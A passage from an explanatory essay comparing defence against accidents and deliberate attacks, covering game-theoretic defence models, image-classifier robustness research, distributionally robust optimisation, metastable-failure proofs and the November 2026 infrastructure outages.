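Minimising the largest loss also assumes that an attack will happen. If the probability of an attack is q, moving one unit from B to A reduces expected attack losses by 10q and raises expected accident losses by 3, so it lowers the total expected loss only if q is above 30%. A defender who ignores the probability of an attack may give up a lot of protection against accidents for a small reduction in expected attack losses. But q is hard to estimate, partly because it can depend on how much the defender spends.

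### An attacker who responds to spending

Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, let the attacker choose how much effort to make. The defender divides spending between protection from terrorism and protection from natural disasters. In one of their examples, the probability that an attack does damage is

P = a / (10 · (a + d + c))

where a is the attacker's effort, d is the spending on defence and c is the security the target has without any spending. The probability of damage from a natural disaster depends only on what the defender spends against disasters.

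If success is worth u to the attacker and each unit of effort costs 1, the attacker does best by choosing a to maximise u · P − a, which gives

a = √(u · (d + c) / 10) − d − c

whenever this is positive, and no effort otherwise. The table uses c = 1 and u = 500. Its last column shows what a defender would predict by assuming that the attacker's effort stays the same.

| Spending on defence | Attacker's effort | Probability of damage | Prediction with fixed effort |
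|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 11.5 | 12.5 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 49 | 0 | 0% | 1.1% |

Moderate spending on defence makes this attacker try twice as hard, so the defence achieves less than the defender expected. Heavy spending makes the attack unprofitable, so the defence achieves more than expected. Neither effect occurs with a flood wall, because the next flood does not respond to what the defender spends.

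Defences can also deter an attacker who responds to spending, but only if the attacker can see them. Zhuang and Bier prove that, if the attacker has a single best response, a defender who invests first and lets the attacker see the result does at least as well as one who keeps it secret. If the two sides choose without seeing each other's choice, defence never deters the attack completely, because a defender who expected no attack would have no reason to pay for defence.

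Having many targets weakens defences against attack, because the attacker can switch to whichever target is still poorly defended. In a numerical example from Zhuang and Bier, a defender with a single target spends 1 unit protecting it from terrorism and nothing on disasters. When they add a second target that the attacker values 30 times as much, the defender spends 0.4 units protecting the first target from disasters only and 0.5 units protecting the second from terrorism. They conclude that having many targets favours disaster protection and all-hazards measures over hardening each target against attack. This argument does not apply to intelligence work or border security, which protect every target at once.

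The model assumes that each side knows the other's values and that a target is either destroyed or unharmed. Zhuang and Bier offer it for qualitative insight, not for setting budgets. The reversal in the table depends on the particular formula, but the general point holds under much weaker assumptions. Anyone who estimates the benefit of a defence from past attacks has to consider what the attackers will do next.

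### When an opponent reads the estimate

Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident or a dam failure with probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the probabilities of individual events with their consequences. After 2001 the US Department of Homeland Security applied the same approach to terrorism, multiplying the probability of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that the method is generally unjustified when the opponent can reason about it.

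Publishing an estimate of which attacks are likely can make it wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker chooses the third, avoiding the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them and the bottom two because they would probably fail. The attacks that the experts thought most likely then never happen. Publication can also make an estimate come true if an unsure attacker tries whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed, in which case a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

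Secrecy does not solve the problem, because the attacker may learn something the defender does not know. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills 1 million people if the defender has done nothing. The defender can cut that to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. A standard analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should defend only against B.

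Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and the attacker uses B. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which works 30% of the time.

| Defence | Lives saved if the attacker uses B | Lives saved if the attacker turns to A | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on B | 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 | 0 | 540,000 |
| Split between both | 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000 | 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 96,000 | 576,000 |

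Splitting the defence saves 36,000 more lives than defending only B. The defender's original probabilities were correct, but they described what the attacker knew before doing research. If that research could not change which plan looked better, defending only B would be right.

Past records can mislead for a similar reason. In another invented example, plan B worked better than plan A for both skilled attackers (91% success against 50%) and unskilled ones (10% against 5%). Yet A succeeded in 46% of all past attempts and B in only 11%, because skilled attackers had made almost all of their attempts with A, while unskilled attackers had used B about ten times as often as A. A defender who relied on the overall rates would strengthen A, and if attackers then switched to B, each group's success rate would roughly double. The 91% comes from only 11 attempts, so a real analyst could not be sure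 of it, but the problem does not depend on the exact figure.

Brown and Cox recommend listing all the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across that list. They say that no comparable limitation applies to natural hazards or engineered systems. This is true of storms, but too strong for systems that people run. If a company estimates that its robotaxis will rarely need help and cuts its remote staff accordingly, the estimate makes the next blackout worse without making one more likely.

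### Whether defences carry over in machine learning

Separate tests measure an image classifier's robustness to chance corruptions and to an opponent's attacks. A developer with one training budget for both would like to know whether improving one score also improves the other.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that a classifier's weaknesses to noise and to attack have a common source in its error set, which contains every input it gets wrong. Robustness to noise depends on how much of the space around the original picture the error set fills, while robustness to attack depends on how close the nearest error is to that picture.

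For a linear classifier, whose two answers meet along a flat boundary, one quantity determines the other. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value, and μ (below one half) the share of noisy pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The distance to the nearest error is then

distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative probability. If σ is 0.1 and μ is 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A small photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so the same noise typically moves the picture by 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy picture. Random noise spreads over thousands of directions and finds an error once in 100 tries, but an attacker can go straight to the boundary.

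Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still held. They used three networks for small photographs and two for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then ran an attack program to look for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to the error it found was close to the linear prediction. On average, training on noisy pictures and training against attacks each improved robustness to both noise and attacks, though each helped most with the problem it was designed for.

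The formula also implies that robustness to attack requires a very low error rate on noisy pictures. For the nearest error to be at a distance of 0.5, with the same noise, a linear classifier could get only about 3 noisy pictures in 10 million wrong.

Researchers add noise to a picture deliberately, however, and an ordinary new photograph differs from the training data in other ways. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as blur, simulated fog and attacks. Others used unmodified images, including a newly collected ImageNet test set, household objects in unusual scenes and neighbouring frames of a video.

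A more accurate model usually does better on every test, which can look like robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore measured what they call effective robustness:

ρ = (accuracy on the shifted test) − (accuracy expected from the standard test)

The expected accuracy is an estimate based on models that had received no special robustness training. If such models usually get 68% on the new photographs when they get 80% on the standard test, a model that gets 80% on the standard test and 70% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

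Robustness to synthetic damage was a poor predictor of robustness to the newly collected photographs. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for attacks, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Training on larger and more varied collections was the only method that helped with several natural shifts, and it helped only a little. In the best case, it reduced the loss of accuracy on the new photographs from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Some models trained on 100 times the usual amount of data showed no improvement.

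Training against attacks had mixed results. On one set of video frames, models trained this way coped better with small changes between frames than their standard accuracy would predict, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the training had lowered their accuracy so much that comparable ordinary models still did better by an average of 8.5 points. On a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, one model trained against attacks beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points.

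These results are compatible with those of Ford and colleagues. Noise and attacks both alter the colour values of an existing picture, and a classifier can learn to ignore such changes without learning what a chair looks like from above. Both studies tested classifiers from 2020 or earlier, so the figures are dated, but they are still a good reason to test a defence on the kind of change it is meant to withstand.

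#### When attack training helps and when it hurts

*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that attack training helped software that identifies birds from recordings generalize under distribution shifts. It also cites studies in which attack training reduced accuracy on clean data, especially where training data were plentiful. Earlier research found that attack training can make a model rely more on spurious features, such as the grass behind a dog.

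Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied this in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, using a model simple enough to solve. Each input has a core feature that always agrees with the label and a spurious feature that agrees with it in only some of the training data. The researchers trained a linear classifier, altered the training data to attack it, and trained a new classifier on the altered data. They then tested the new classifier on data in which the spurious feature carried no information.

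The outcome depended on how strongly the spurious feature matched the label and on whether the spurious or the core feature was easier to tell apart. If the attack could move every measurement by the same small amount, training on the altered data often made the classifier more robust to the shift. When the spurious match was moderate, training helped in a wide range of cases. When the match was very strong, it helped only if the core feature was easier to tell apart. If the spurious feature was easier, the classifier came to rely on it even more.

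A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the dog's shape puts a typical picture 3 units from the boundary between the answers, and the grass puts it 1 unit away. An attack that reduces each distance by 0.5 removes a sixth of the evidence from the shape and half of that from the grass, so the classifier learns to rely on the shape. If the grass is the clearer signal, the same attack leads the classifier to rely on the grass.

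The benefit mostly disappeared when the attack was limited in total size and could concentrate on the feature the classifier used most. Wang and colleagues confirmed their results on artificial data, including with ordinary attack training, which alters the data again at every step. But they used linear classifiers, and they say measuring how easily real features can be told apart remains difficult. A hospital therefore can't yet use the result to predict whether attack training will help its X-ray classifier with a new scanner.

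### Treating nature as a limited adversary

Distributionally robust optimisation is a compromise between trusting one set of probabilities and preparing for the worst imaginable event. The defender starts with an estimated distribution, allows for every distribution within a certain distance of it, and chooses the decision that does best against the worst of them. In symbols, the defender chooses d to minimise

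max over Q in U of E_Q[loss(d)]

Here E_Q is the expected loss if Q is the true distribution, and U is the ambiguity set, which contains all the distributions the defender considers possible. Nature is treated as an opponent who may choose any distribution in U but none outside it.

The two-site example shows how the size of the set matters. Accidents have a total probability of 0.5, with 0.1 at A and 0.4 at B. Suppose the defender fears that up to r of B's probability really belongs to A.

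| r | Worst expected loss with all four units at B | Worst expected loss with all four units at A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 30 |
| 0.15 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 34 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 30 |

If r is below 0.15, the defender should still put everything into B. Above 0.15, the best allocation is the one that would be best against an attacker, even though nobody is attacking. If the original estimate was right, that allocation raises the expected loss from 18 to 30 units.

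Gotoh and Kim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the method as a trade-off between performance and robustness, and suggest choosing the size of the set of distributions by calculating the trade-off at each size. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization*, a 2026 paper, explains that a set that is too large makes decisions needlessly cautious, while one that is too small does not protect. A common way of building the set can also admit distributions that have little to do with the problem, so the defender gives up performance to guard against changes that could not happen.

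The performance lost to robustness varies a lot between problems. Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied automatic controllers that keep a system near a target, comparing a robust controller with an ideal one that knows the true distribution of disturbances. The robust controller's performance loss grows at most in proportion to the radius of the ambiguity set when the radius is small, and at most in proportion to the square of the radius when it is larger. In a similar control problem, *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) found that a robust policy lost little performance when the original estimate was correct.

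*Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) reports a moderate loss of plan quality from making plans for where to place resources more robust. An 18% gain in robustness lowered the plan's quality under expected conditions by 10.7%, and most of the gain was possible with a loss of under 3%. When the ambiguity set was very small, the ranking of the options did not change and the planner gained nothing, just as a small r changes nothing in the two-site example. All these losses come from calculations and simulations in which the researchers knew what the disturbances could be.

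In machine learning, the kind of change an attacker is allowed to make matters as much as its size. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes using a learned model of how pictures vary naturally, instead of tiny changes to colour values, and searching those realistic variations for difficult training examples. These examples are closer to what a classifier will meet by chance, but the training protects only against the kinds of variation that the learned model covers.

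### Proving that a system recovers from an imagined adversary

Engineers can use an imagined adversary for whole computer systems too. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, propose this as protection against metastable failures, which continue after the event that triggered them has ended. They trace these failures to cycles in which each component's attempt to recover disturbs the next component. Because such cycles are hard to find in advance, an engineer can instead specify an adversary with certain powers, such as crashing servers, and prove that the system returns to normal after anything this adversary does. The proof covers every fault the adversary could trigger, including undiscovered ones.

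They applied the method to an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active, and each active server regularly sent it a short message to show that it was working. If the messages stopped, the manager put the silent server to sleep and woke an idle one. The failure developed in four steps:

1. Some servers crashed, and the rest became overloaded.
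2. The overloaded servers were too busy to send their messages on time.
3. The manager put them to sleep at once, but their replacements took longer to wake.
4. The replacements woke to find too few active servers, became overloaded and missed their own messages.

The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered. Every component was doing what its designers intended.

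Farahbakhsh and colleagues redesigned the manager so that it delays each sleep command until the pending wake-up commands have taken effect. If T is the time after which the manager considers a server silent, the rule is

delay before sleep > time to wake a server + T

If waking takes 60 seconds and T is 10 seconds, the manager must wait more than 70 seconds. The proof then shows that enough servers are always waking to restore the minimum, that no sleep command takes effect before those servers are awake, and that the manager stops sending sleep commands once the minimum is reached. The redesign did not rely on knowing that overload delayed the messages, which engineers had worked out only after the incident.

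The proof assumes that the adversary can crash servers but cannot drop the manager's commands or make a server wake more slowly than expected. It also assumes that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. The model is much simpler than the real platform, with about 250 lines of code for the manager and servers together. The researchers call their method a modest first step towards software for live use, and they expect new adversaries to reveal new weaknesses, as happens in security research.

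Some failures have triggers that a designer would not think to include in a model. In an earlier incident that Farahbakhsh and colleagues recount, the air conditioning failed and a server overheated. A temperature manager put the server to sleep, and the program that distributed work treated it as idle and sent it more. A model in which the adversary can only crash servers would not have exposed this cycle, because it leaves out temperature. Similarly, an adversary able to reroute traffic and remove servers at peak load could recreate the conditions of the Microsoft outage, but the proof would not reveal the defect if the model left out competition for locks.

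The proof also requires that the adversary eventually stop and that every crashed server recover, although the adversary may act for an unknown length of time. Accidents usually meet these conditions, but a real attacker who sees the system recovering can crash the servers again.

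## Arguments for and against giving accidents the same weight as attacks

After the outages of November 2026, several officials and security specialists argued that the cause of a disruption matters less than its effects. Starks (2026) reports in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* that Nick Andersen, acting director of CISA, wanted systems to withstand a bad patch or a failed modernisation as well as an attack. "At the end of the day, people just care about the outcomes," Andersen said. He suspected that alarm over flaws found by AI had made people forget this. One argument against equal weight is that an attacker who can strike again after each recovery looks worse than an accident that ends by itself.

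### Three meanings of equal seriousness

Giving accidents the same weight as attacks can mean three things. An organisation can give them equal priority, spending money and attention wherever that prevents the most harm, whatever the cause. It can look for accidental failures the way it looks for attacks, for example by asking what a clever opponent would do. It can also apply the same rules and teams to both, so that one definition covers both, one team investigates both, and it reports both to regulators on the same terms.

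A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a city can spend as much on fires as on burglaries without sending detectives to every fire. Andersen's remarks support equal priority but don't settle who should handle an outage. The EU's NIS2 directive comes closer to equal rules because it requires organisations to report both serious accidents and attacks.

### Harm to the people who lose a function

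One argument for giving accidents the same weight as attacks is that losing a critical function can do the same harm to the people who depend on it, whatever the cause. If flights are stopped, a passenger can miss a wedding whether the cause was a technician's mistake or a hacker.

This comparison assumes that the outage has the same length and timing whatever its cause, but attackers rarely leave these unchanged. In August 2021 the FBI and CISA warned that ransomware groups often strike at weekends and on holidays, when few staff are at work. Attackers can also make a machine do the most damaging thing it can. In October 2026, hackers took remote control of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiling food and starting fires, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*. A faulty update could have switched off as many refrigerators, but it would have been unlikely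 to start fires too.

Theft causes a kind of harm that most outages do not. In February 2024, attackers broke into Change Healthcare, which handles medical payments across the United States. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a ransom of $22 million, and a second group then demanded more money for the stolen files, which covered about 190 million people. A bad update might have stopped the same payments, but it would not have given criminals those files.

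Defenders of equal priority can accept all of this and count the extra harm. Suppose a hospital loses its records for ten hours in an accident, and later loses them for ten hours in an attack that also exposes 100,000 patients' files. The ten hours deserve the same weight both times, and the attack deserves more in total because of the exposed files. Accidents can also happen at bad times. Microsoft's gateways failed as American demand peaked, and overloads tend to happen at busy times because high load helps cause them.

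An attack still deserves more attention in its first hours than an accident that has done the same visible damage, because intent can be a sign of harm that has not yet appeared. After an accident, engineers can usually restore the last good version and restart. After an intrusion, they also have to find out whether the attacker left a way back in, and they may have to rebuild machines that seem healthy. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that made infected computers unusable. The shipping company Maersk then reinstalled about 45,000 computers in ten days.

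One could also argue that malice itself does harm, because people fear an enemy more than a faulty router. This argument is a reconstruction and has no named advocate. The fear is real and harmful, but the November accidents caused it too. The Straits Times' *Tech paranoia intensifies in US after outages roil public trust* describes a surge in purchases of water, batteries and long-lasting food at the retailer Costco, whose website had sold out of most of its expensive generators by 15 November.

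### How much disruption accidents cause

Telecommunications has the longest official record of incidents in Europe. Operators report serious incidents to national authorities, which send summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) sorts the incidents by cause and measures them in user-hours. If 1,000 people lose phone service for three hours, that is 3,000 user-hours.

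| Cause | Incidents, 2024 | User-hours lost, 2024 | Average per incident, 2024 | Average per incident, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 548 million | 4.8 million | 35.8 million |
| Human errors | 35 | 402 million | 11.5 million | 5.7 million |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 605 million | 24.2 million | 6.0 million |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 184 million | 12.3 million | 13.4 million |

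Malicious actions made up 8% of incidents in 2024 and about 11% of the lost user-hours. The average malicious incident led to about a third more lost user-hours than the average accident in 2024, but only about half as many in 2023. The ranking changes because a few very large accidents dominate the totals. Faulty software changes caused the loss of 2,731 million user-hours in 2023, or 70% of all losses, and more than 500 million in 2024, nearly three times as many as all malicious actions that year.

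Computer attacks caused almost none of the malicious losses. Arson accounted for 93 million of the 184 million user-hours, deliberate cable cuts for 61 million and cable theft for 30 million. Over the longer period from 2012 to 2024, however, nearly half of the 114 malicious incidents (out of 1,930 reported) involved denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic.

These figures are good evidence about outages but poor evidence about theft, because the authorities agreed to concentrate on interruptions. Of the 188 incidents in 2024, 178 were outages. An intruder who copied every customer's call records without cutting anyone off would add nothing to the user-hours. Reporting thresholds have also changed over time, so Naydenov and colleagues advise caution about trends.

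Newer figures for finance come from the European Supervisory Authorities' *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), the first yearly count under DORA. It records 3,383 major incidents in 2025, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), and the supervisors say the direct effect on clients and transactions was generally limited. Another law firm's summary, Katten's *ESAs publish first report on major ICT-related incidents under DORA* (2026), puts the cybersecurity-related share at 10%, or about 340 incidents.

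The causes in finance resemble those in telecommunications. Ropes & Gray's *Lessons from the European Supervisory Authorities' first DORA major incident report* lists system failure or malfunction as a cause in about 50% of incidents, external events in 32%, process failures in 19% and human error in 12%. The shares total more than 100%, presumably because an incident can have several causes. Firms also reported differently across countries and sectors, as expected in the first year.

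#### One large attack and one large accident

The NotPetya attack and the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 are useful to compare because both reached their first victims through software updates. NotPetya's makers tampered with an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and the malware then spread from computer to computer. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that a White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike update cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

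NotPetya looks about twice as costly as the CrowdStrike outage, but the estimates cover different groups. The NotPetya figure includes victims around the world, while the CrowdStrike figure leaves out hospitals, governments, foreign companies and smaller firms outside the list. If those groups together lost as much as the companies on the list, the outage cost about $10.8 billion. Both figures are rough and unaudited, but they support the modest claim that an accident can do damage on the scale of one of the most destructive cyberattacks on record.

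#### What counts leave out

One reconstructed objection is that past incidents may be a poor guide to the worst attacks, because those attacks are rare. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that cuts off 400 million Europeans for 50 hours. Such an attack would cause a loss of 20 billion user-hours, so the expected loss is 200 million user-hours a year, more than malicious actions caused in 2024. Yet there is an 88% chance that 13 years of records would contain no such attack.

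Like an attack, a defect in equipment that most operators share could cut off hundreds of millions of people, and a 13-year record could easily contain no such accident. So far, the largest swings in the telecommunications data have come from faulty software. Whether a catastrophic attack is more likely than a catastrophic accident depends on what hostile states intend and how many hidden defects operators share, neither of which can be determined from records of past incidents.

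Counting attacks more thoroughly would not solve the problem. ENISA's separate survey of threats recorded 4,875 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025, according to ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*. CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across Europe* reports that 77% were denial-of-service attacks, but that ransomware did the most damage. An organisation that set its priorities by the number of attacks would prepare for denial-of-service attacks ahead of ransomware.

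The *Report on major ICT-related incidents in the EU financial sector 2025* (2026) by CNMV, Spain's securities regulator, suggests that the small number of cybersecurity incidents shows that existing measures work. If so, a bank that cut its security budget because only 10% of incidents were attacks would soon have more attacks. The same reasoning applies to accidents, since a year with few of them may be the result of expensive testing.

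Giving accidents and attacks equal priority doesn't mean dividing the budget in proportion to past losses. In the 2024 telecommunications data, preventing 1% of the accidental losses would have saved as many user-hours as preventing about 8.5% of the malicious ones. This makes preventing accidents attractive, but an operator still has to work out which of the two reductions costs less.

### Whether an attacker could use the same weakness

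Marcus Rogers, who directs the Cyber Forensics Lab at Purdue Polytechnic Institute, gave a different reason for taking the November outages seriously. If a tiny human error could bring these systems down, he asked in the Los Angeles Times, "how much easier is it then for a targeted attack"? Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 made a similar point to Bloomberg, in the story that The Straits Times carried. He said complex systems fail in "boring ways" far more often than through an adversary, but he found it worrying that organisations can bring down their own systems without an attacker.

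One objection is that many accidents need conditions that no outsider can arrange. For example, the flood from El Dorado needed a technician on site and a hidden fault in a fibre line, and Cloudflare's failure in November 2025 needed someone who could change an internal database.

Rogers's "how much easier" argument also leaves out how many chances staff have to cause a failure. Suppose a company's engineers make 10,000 changes a year and one change stops the service. Each change then has only a 0.01% chance of stopping it, so the system is not easy to break. It fails because people with full access work on it all day, whereas an attacker has to gain that access first.

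Rogers's argument is stronger when the trigger and the weakness are considered separately. A run of bad luck at El Dorado triggered the failure, but the underlying weakness was that a modest flood of messages could destabilise old routers across the country. Someone who took control of another device on the network might have been able to send such a flood on purpose, without a faulty fibre line. In Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford used the language of security, saying "We learned about a vulnerability in the system."

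An intruder can also create some of the conditions for a failure and wait for the rest to occur by chance. Suppose a failure needs three independent conditions, each present on 1% of days. All three coincide by chance on one day in a million. An intruder who can create two of them has to wait only for the third, which takes 100 days on average. Outsiders do sometimes gain inside access, as the NotPetya attackers did through a trusted supplier.

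Some accidental failures would be hard for an attacker to cause or of little use to one. An attacker is unlikely to start an epidemic to disrupt a hospital's sepsis alert, and may never be interested in a model's errors on a new group of patients. Engineers can judge a case by listing the conditions the failure needed and asking who could create each one. If an intruder could create most of them, the repair is also a job for the security team. If not, the failure may still deserve urgent attention because of the harm it does by accident.

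### Telling an accident from an attack

During an outage, engineers often have to act before they know its cause. Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 is a well-documented example. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, published a long account the same day, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), which includes a timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
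| 11:28 | Visitors to customers' websites begin to see errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:35 | Engineers open an incident call |
| 13:05 | Workarounds for two services reduce the damage |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the oversized file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the system from producing new files |
| 14:30 | Most traffic flows normally again |
| 17:06 | All services work |

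Besides the on-and-off failures, two other clues suggested an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment so that it stays up when Cloudflare fails, went down at the same time. Engineers also knew of a recent series of huge denial-of-service attacks by Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices, and worried in their chat that it was now attacking Cloudflare.

The failure of the status page was a coincidence. The engineers' suspicion was still reasonable, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10% of serious outages are attacks. A clue that is five times as likely in an attack as in an accident raises that probability to 36%:

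(0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.36

A second, independent clue of the same strength raises the probability of an attack to 74%. A sensible engineer would then expect an attack and would be wrong about one time in four.

Prince does not say when the engineers stopped suspecting an attack. They were not confident that the file was the cause until more than two hours after the first errors, and the main phase of the outage lasted about three. In the meantime they tried manipulating traffic and limiting accounts, neither of which could repair a bad file. Wrongly assuming an accident can do more harm, because engineers may restart a machine and destroy the evidence of an intrusion, or restore a service that the attacker still controls.

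Some of the recovery work would have been the same after an attack. Once traffic returned, a backlog of login attempts and retries slowed the customer control panel until engineers gave it more capacity at about 15:30.

Accidents and attacks can also overlap. Marty Puranik, who runs the hosting company Atlantic.Net, pointed out in Fox 5 Atlanta's *FAA ground stop, bank outages spark concern despite White House denial* that hackers looking for flaws may accidentally cause an outage by sending too many requests.

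#### Alarm and denials in November 2026

The public had much the same difficulty a year later. IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* counted 13 faults reported by users or companies within days. The organisations involved confirmed nine of them and did not blame hackers for any of the nine. Social media posts warned of a national blackout, and fact-checkers found a manipulated video in which President Trump seemed to announce one.

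Officials denied an attack quickly and repeatedly. "It's fine," Trump told reporters. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said each outage had its own cause and none involved a hostile actor, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*. *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that homeland security and intelligence officials told a House committee on 18 November that routine maintenance and patching caused the disruptions.

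Many people did not believe the outages were accidental. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* describes a survey of 1,050 likely voters on 18, 19 and 22 November, in which 46% thought the outages were part of a coordinated cyberattack, 28% thought they were a coincidence and 26% were unsure. In YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026), 65% of Americans were somewhat or very worried about major cyberattacks. In *America's outages expose a crisis of trust*, the columnist Dalia Al-Aqidi blames an older distrust of government, citing a 2024 survey in which 59% of Americans trusted the federal government only some of the time and 17% never did.

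Some experts were dissatisfied too. Vasant Dhar, who teaches data science at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything. Rogers objected that companies said they did not know the cause and, at the same time, that it was not an attack. He asked, "if you don't know, how do you know it's not a cyberattack?"

Investigators can sometimes tell whether a failure was an accident before they fully understand it. If the trouble starts while a technician is installing a device and stops when engineers disconnect that site, the installation very likely triggered it, even if nobody can yet explain why the routers failed. Four days after the ground stop, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that its root cause was still unclear, which was compatible with good evidence against an attack. But early evidence does not justify flatly denying an attack. Homeland Security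 Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave a better answer when he told Fox News that he was 98% certain hackers were not involved.

T.J. Marlin, founder of Guardrail Technologies, called it "statistically improbable" that the outages were a pure coincidence and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency. Lance Ulanoff, in TechRadar's *Hey, you stuffing cash into your mattress*, called the outages a coincidence and some of the news coverage irresponsible. Neither said how often such outages normally happen, the figure that would decide the matter.

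Suppose 500 organisations are prominent enough for an outage to make national news. If each has one every three years on average, at random times, about one week in ten will have six or more. If each has one every ten years, such a week will occur about once in 40 years. Journalists also report small faults more readily once a run of outages is in the news, so the number of headlines exaggerates the cluster. Herbert Lin of Stanford University expressed a view consistent with this uncertainty when he said that a common agent behind the failures seemed very unlikely but that nobody could rule it out.

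Meanwhile, a real attack drew less notice from its intended victims. Hackers had inserted code into web pages through the tool Optimizely, allegedly to steal visitors' data and card details, but the pages kept loading normally. How alarming an event looks is therefore a poor guide to whether it is an attack.

Accidents and attacks resemble each other, which is a strong reason to begin the response to both in the same way. It is a weaker reason to treat them alike for months afterwards, because by then investigators usually know which one occurred. The public confusion in November was mainly a reason for organisations to explain themselves sooner and more precisely.

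### Scarce security staff

The following arguments for treating accidents separately from attacks, which concern staffing, deterrence and secrecy, are reconstructions, and no named author makes them in this form.

One argument against equal weight is that security analysts would have less time for intruders if every outage also went to them. Analysts are expensive and hard to find, and AI has given them more to do. The Straits Times reports that Google fixed 433 flaws in one update to its Chrome browser in July 2026, compared with 11 in an equivalent update a year earlier. Arun Sundararajan of New York University told ABC News that tools for finding flaws have improved dramatically but the means of correcting them have not kept pace.

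Suppose a bank has 20 analysts who each work 220 days a year, and it has 100 serious incidents a year, of which 10 are attacks and 90 are accidents. If each accident takes 20 analyst days to investigate, accidents would use 1,800 of the team's 4,400 days, or about 41%. Much of that time would go to problems that a database engineer could solve faster.

This is a good argument against a single team, but it barely weakens the case for equal priority. A bank can take accidents seriously by hiring more people who understand databases. However, it may have to pay them from the security budget, and then its managers must decide which loss they would rather risk.

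Security staff also cannot ignore accidents altogether. During its outage, Cloudflare temporarily lost access to a source it uses to detect spam, so its email filter became less accurate. Somebody who understands attackers has to know when an accident has weakened a defence, even if someone else repairs that defence.

### Deterrence and blame

Governments can arrest, sanction or retaliate against attackers, which may deter future attacks but not accidents such as a fault in a fibre line. Investigators who hope to prosecute an attacker must also preserve evidence to a legal standard, which slows repairs and would be pointless after most accidents.

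The cause of a failure can also determine who pays for the losses. After the NotPetya attack, insurers refused to cover the drug company Merck's losses, arguing that its policies excluded acts of war. They could not have made that argument about a faulty update. Two New Jersey courts ruled for Merck before the parties settled in 2024.

Deterrence has limits, however. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but charges do little to deter people whose own government protects them. Deterrence can also apply to accidents, because contract penalties, lawsuits and lost business give suppliers reasons to be careful. Duffy blamed L3Harris for the ground stop and promised senators stricter oversight of contractors, according to WPXI's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*.

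Too much blame can make accidents harder to prevent, because a technician who expects punishment may hide a near miss that others could have learned from. Bedford told Congress that the state of the air traffic system was "all of our fault" and asked it to focus on repairs, though he had an interest in spreading the blame because his agency supervised the contractor.

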